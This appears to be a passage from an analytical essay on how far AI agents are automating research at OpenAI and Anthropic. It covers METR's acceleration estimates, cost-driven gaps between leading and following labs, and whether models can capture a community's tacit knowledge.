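OpenAI and Anthropic have far better data on agents at work, but they choose what to publish. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company also estimated that its agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

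A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave more detail. Agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). ByteDance was advertising for specialists in inference. The 79% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the runs were faulty, because if four in five runs were healthy, an agent that always reported a healthy run would score about 80%.

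*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on internal tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. If the 12 minutes and the 46% describe the same kind of work, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure.

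Part of that gap may come from the tasks themselves. An employee's request can be vague or even impossible, while METR's tasks have a known solution. Company researchers also know their own code, so they finish a job faster than the newcomers METR usually times, and the same job counts as a shorter one. An agent that struggles because it lacks this local knowledge is missing what an outside rival lacks, but someone at the company has the knowledge and could write it into the request.

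The main evidence about Anthropic comes from METR, an outside group that examined the company's internal data. METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy.

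According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Estimating how fast a company would have moved without AI is also difficult because its compute was growing over the same months.

Before METR's assessment came out, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Nathan Lambert in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026) that the companies' published measurements were not very strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration or of full automation of research. He was most struck that spending by OpenAI's researchers on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. Even that could mislead, because the chart leaves out similar work the researchers may have done earlier in ChatGPT.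 He also doubted that insiders were seeing something specific and alarming that outsiders couldn't. METR's report and OpenAI's record of pretraining losses, both from November, have since strengthened the case that progress has sped up, but they are much weaker evidence that agents have taken over the judgment involved.

### Whether agents narrow the gap or widen it

Agents could help newcomers recover unpublished methods by trial and error. The DAPO team worked out what DeepSeek had left out of its paper by testing one fix after another, and an agent can run that kind of search at night without help from anyone who has done it before. This works when a small experiment gives a clear answer, but it works badly for faults that appear only at scale, such as a change that looked good in Tencent's models with 1.2 billion parameters and made training collapse at 3 billion. Like people, agents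 can find such faults only by paying for the larger run. By Cottier's estimates for projects like GPT-3, free labor alone would have saved only about 6% of the cost, and the larger saving would come from wasting fewer runs.

The model itself also carries know-how. A beginner can learn from a language model trained on thousands of public logs what usually happens when the learning rate is too high, which used to take a colleague. If a company also trains its models on its private code and experiment logs, some of what its engineers know could reach every customer. The company would have strong reasons to prevent that, and it can keep such a model for its own staff.

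How much that matters depends on when followers get access. Suppose a leader advances by one unit a month, a follower is six months behind, and AI of a certain strength doubles a developer's pace. If the leader keeps that AI to itself, the follower speeds up only when it has built its own, six months later. It is then still six months behind, but the gap has grown from six units to 12. If the leader sells access at once, both speed up together and the gap stays at six units, which at the doubled pace puts the follower only three months behind.

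The example assumes that the follower can use agents as heavily as the leader, which is unlikely. OpenAI's heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. If each of Marin's ten staff spent that much for 250 days, the total would be $57.5 million. Epoch AI made the same point in April. It thought the gains from running more AI on one's own research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The leaders also have more finished runs to learn from, and in Zhao's experiment the forecasts improved as the collection of past runs grew. Agents that log everything they try will add to the leaders' collections, which will be written down but withheld.

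### What a community knows

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that language models cannot reach a scientific community's collective tacit knowledge, because a model trained on text did not take part in the experts' conversation. The models' weakness at designing evaluations and choosing what to investigate fits this argument.

Communities leave records of their judgments, such as votes, prizes and decisions to accept papers, even when nobody can state the reasons. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 317 million such judgments. They tried to predict them with the best written criteria and programs they could find, and separately with a model trained directly on the texts and verdicts. The written criteria accounted for at least 85% of what was predictable in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but for as little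 as 61% in peer review, fiction and humor. The trained model captured the rest without anyone putting it into words.

The written criteria tended to miss more of a judgment when more people had helped make it, which fits Collins's idea that tacit knowledge belongs to the group. Spangher and colleagues do not call the missed part tacit knowledge, because they have ruled out only some other explanations. They also found that the more a model relied on written criteria, the more of the unwritten preference it lost. That is a problem for AI developers, who train agents largely with rubrics and automatic checks.

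Collins and Thorne could answer that predicting a community's past verdicts is different from helping to form the next one. Specialists' opinions keep changing after a model's training data ends. But an agent working inside a company can read its messages and meeting notes, which an outsider's agent cannot, so it may come closer to taking part in specialists' discussions than a model trained on papers.

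A developer could also do without the community where a test exists, such as the loss on held-out text. Chuma and colleagues accept that a system with an exact test can improve within that test, but they doubt that it can go beyond the test, because the community decides what is worth testing. They also see a difficulty for anyone who hopes to catch up by delegating to agents, and cite a study in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without. A group whose agents do the training may end up with a good model but have nobody who can explain why it works, and it would then depend on its agents for the next one.
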